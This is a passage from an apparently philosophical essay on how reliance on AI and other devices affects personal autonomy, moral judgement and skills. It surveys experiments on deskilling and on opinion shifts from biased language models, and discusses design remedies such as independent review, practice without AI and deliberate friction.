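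Devices that both help and harm are a bigger problem. Human memory also invents events, yet we still consider it part of the person. Suppose Jari's device gave him a thousand true memories for every false one. It would be odd to count the device as part of him for the true memories but not for the false one. It makes more sense to ask whether the device improves his capacity to deliberate overall. If it does, we can treat its occasional errors like ordinary lapses of memory, which are his own mistakes but may be excusable. The asymmetry then has a principled basis, though it becomes a matter of degree. A device may also help at first and harm later, as Reko's did.

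A company's control over a device can undermine the user's autonomy whether or not the device counts as part of her. Suppose the company that makes Mari's shirt can switch it off. If the shirt is part of her, the company can remove one of her faculties, and if it is a tool, the company can remove something she can't manage without. Either way, she can make free choices only as long as the company lets her, and Oshana and Garnett think this kind of power over a person undermines autonomy.

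### Navigation, arithmetic and judging what matters

Telakivi and colleagues accept that people have always lost skills to new technology and may not need all of them, but suggest that the capacity to make moral decisions "might be too important to lose". We can examine whether this capacity is special by comparing it with skills that people have already largely handed over to technology.

A driver who can't find her way without an app is stuck if it fails, but she still decides where to go and can usually tell whether she has arrived.

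Arithmetic is a little different, because Ana can let a calculator work out a dose but still needs enough feeling for numbers to notice if the result is ten times too high. People usually get that feeling by doing sums themselves. Liu and colleagues also point out that people need to learn fractions before algebra. So losing a skill later in life can be safe even if never learning it would have been harmful.

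Judging what matters differs from both because people use it to decide what else to hand over to AI. Ana needs it to decide whether navigation is worth practising, whether her assistant's advice is good and whether a better-paid life is a better one. She can check a route by whether it leads to the right address, but checking whether she has chosen well itself requires judgement.

The claim that nobody can outsource such judgements without loss is too strong for single judgements, but convincing for the capacity for judgement as a whole. People often hand over particular judgements for good reasons. Enoch might defer to his friend about a war, and someone in deep grief might let a sister decide for a few months what needs doing. The grieving person may lose nothing, and may recover sooner. But they have chosen someone whose judgement they have reason to trust, and they can take the decisions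 back. If they also let the sister judge whether the arrangement was working and when it should end, nothing in it would depend on their own values any more, even if she chose well.

Ana could also keep the capacity while AI changed the standards she judges by. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. Their posts tended to reflect its bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making similar errors when they worked without it.

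Buijsman and colleagues infer that small changes of this kind could accumulate until people hold values they would reject if they saw how they had acquired them. This is still a prediction, because their evidence covers short periods and particular opinions. None of the experiments on skill described here measures how years of taking AI advice affect moral judgement. They cover detecting polyps, coding, working with fractions and similar tasks, where researchers can count correct answers.

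### Designing AI to protect skills

Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people work of their own instead of having them correct an AI's work. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and either could send the patient for further tests. This took less work and detected more cancers than the usual arrangement of two radiologists. By contrast, the quality of management consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. These results concern the quality of the work. It is reasonable to expect the radiologist's skills to last longer, since she still reads every scan herself, but the study didn't test that.

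A second proposal is regular practice without AI, like the training pilots have to repeat. Buijsman and colleagues know of no evidence yet on whether this works for AI, and Cash and colleagues list it as an open question. The Polish study is a reason for caution, because those doctors were already working without AI on some days, and they found fewer growths on those days. If they were losing skill, unaided work alone didn't prevent it. They might also have needed someone to tell them what they had missed. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, says there is "no established solution against deskilling", as Scientific American reports.

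Designers can also add deliberate friction by making a system slightly less convenient, so that people stop and think. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked an AI for help more often when requests cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. This suggests a small cost could protect learning, though people who were already struggling may have asked more often. Buijsman and colleagues hope friction could also make people notice when their values are shifting, but say this needs more testing.

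The best evidence so far supports changing the kind of help AI gives. The mathematics tutor that questioned students avoided the harm done by the tool that gave them answers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes an experiment on exercise recommendations, in which people later made better decisions on their own if the AI had compared its recommendation with an alternative instead of only defending it. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will be enough while instant answers remain so tempting. A student who dislikes the tutor can open another program. Liu and colleagues want developers to design systems to improve what people can do later, as well as to satisfy them now.

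None of these measures helps people who aren't free to use their skills. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients who ask for opioid painkillers may be addicted. Its prediction can include painkillers bought for a pet. A doctor who asks the patient may discover the mistake, but doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk losing their licence. Practice would keep a doctor's judgement sharp, but the doctor would still risk their licence by acting on it.
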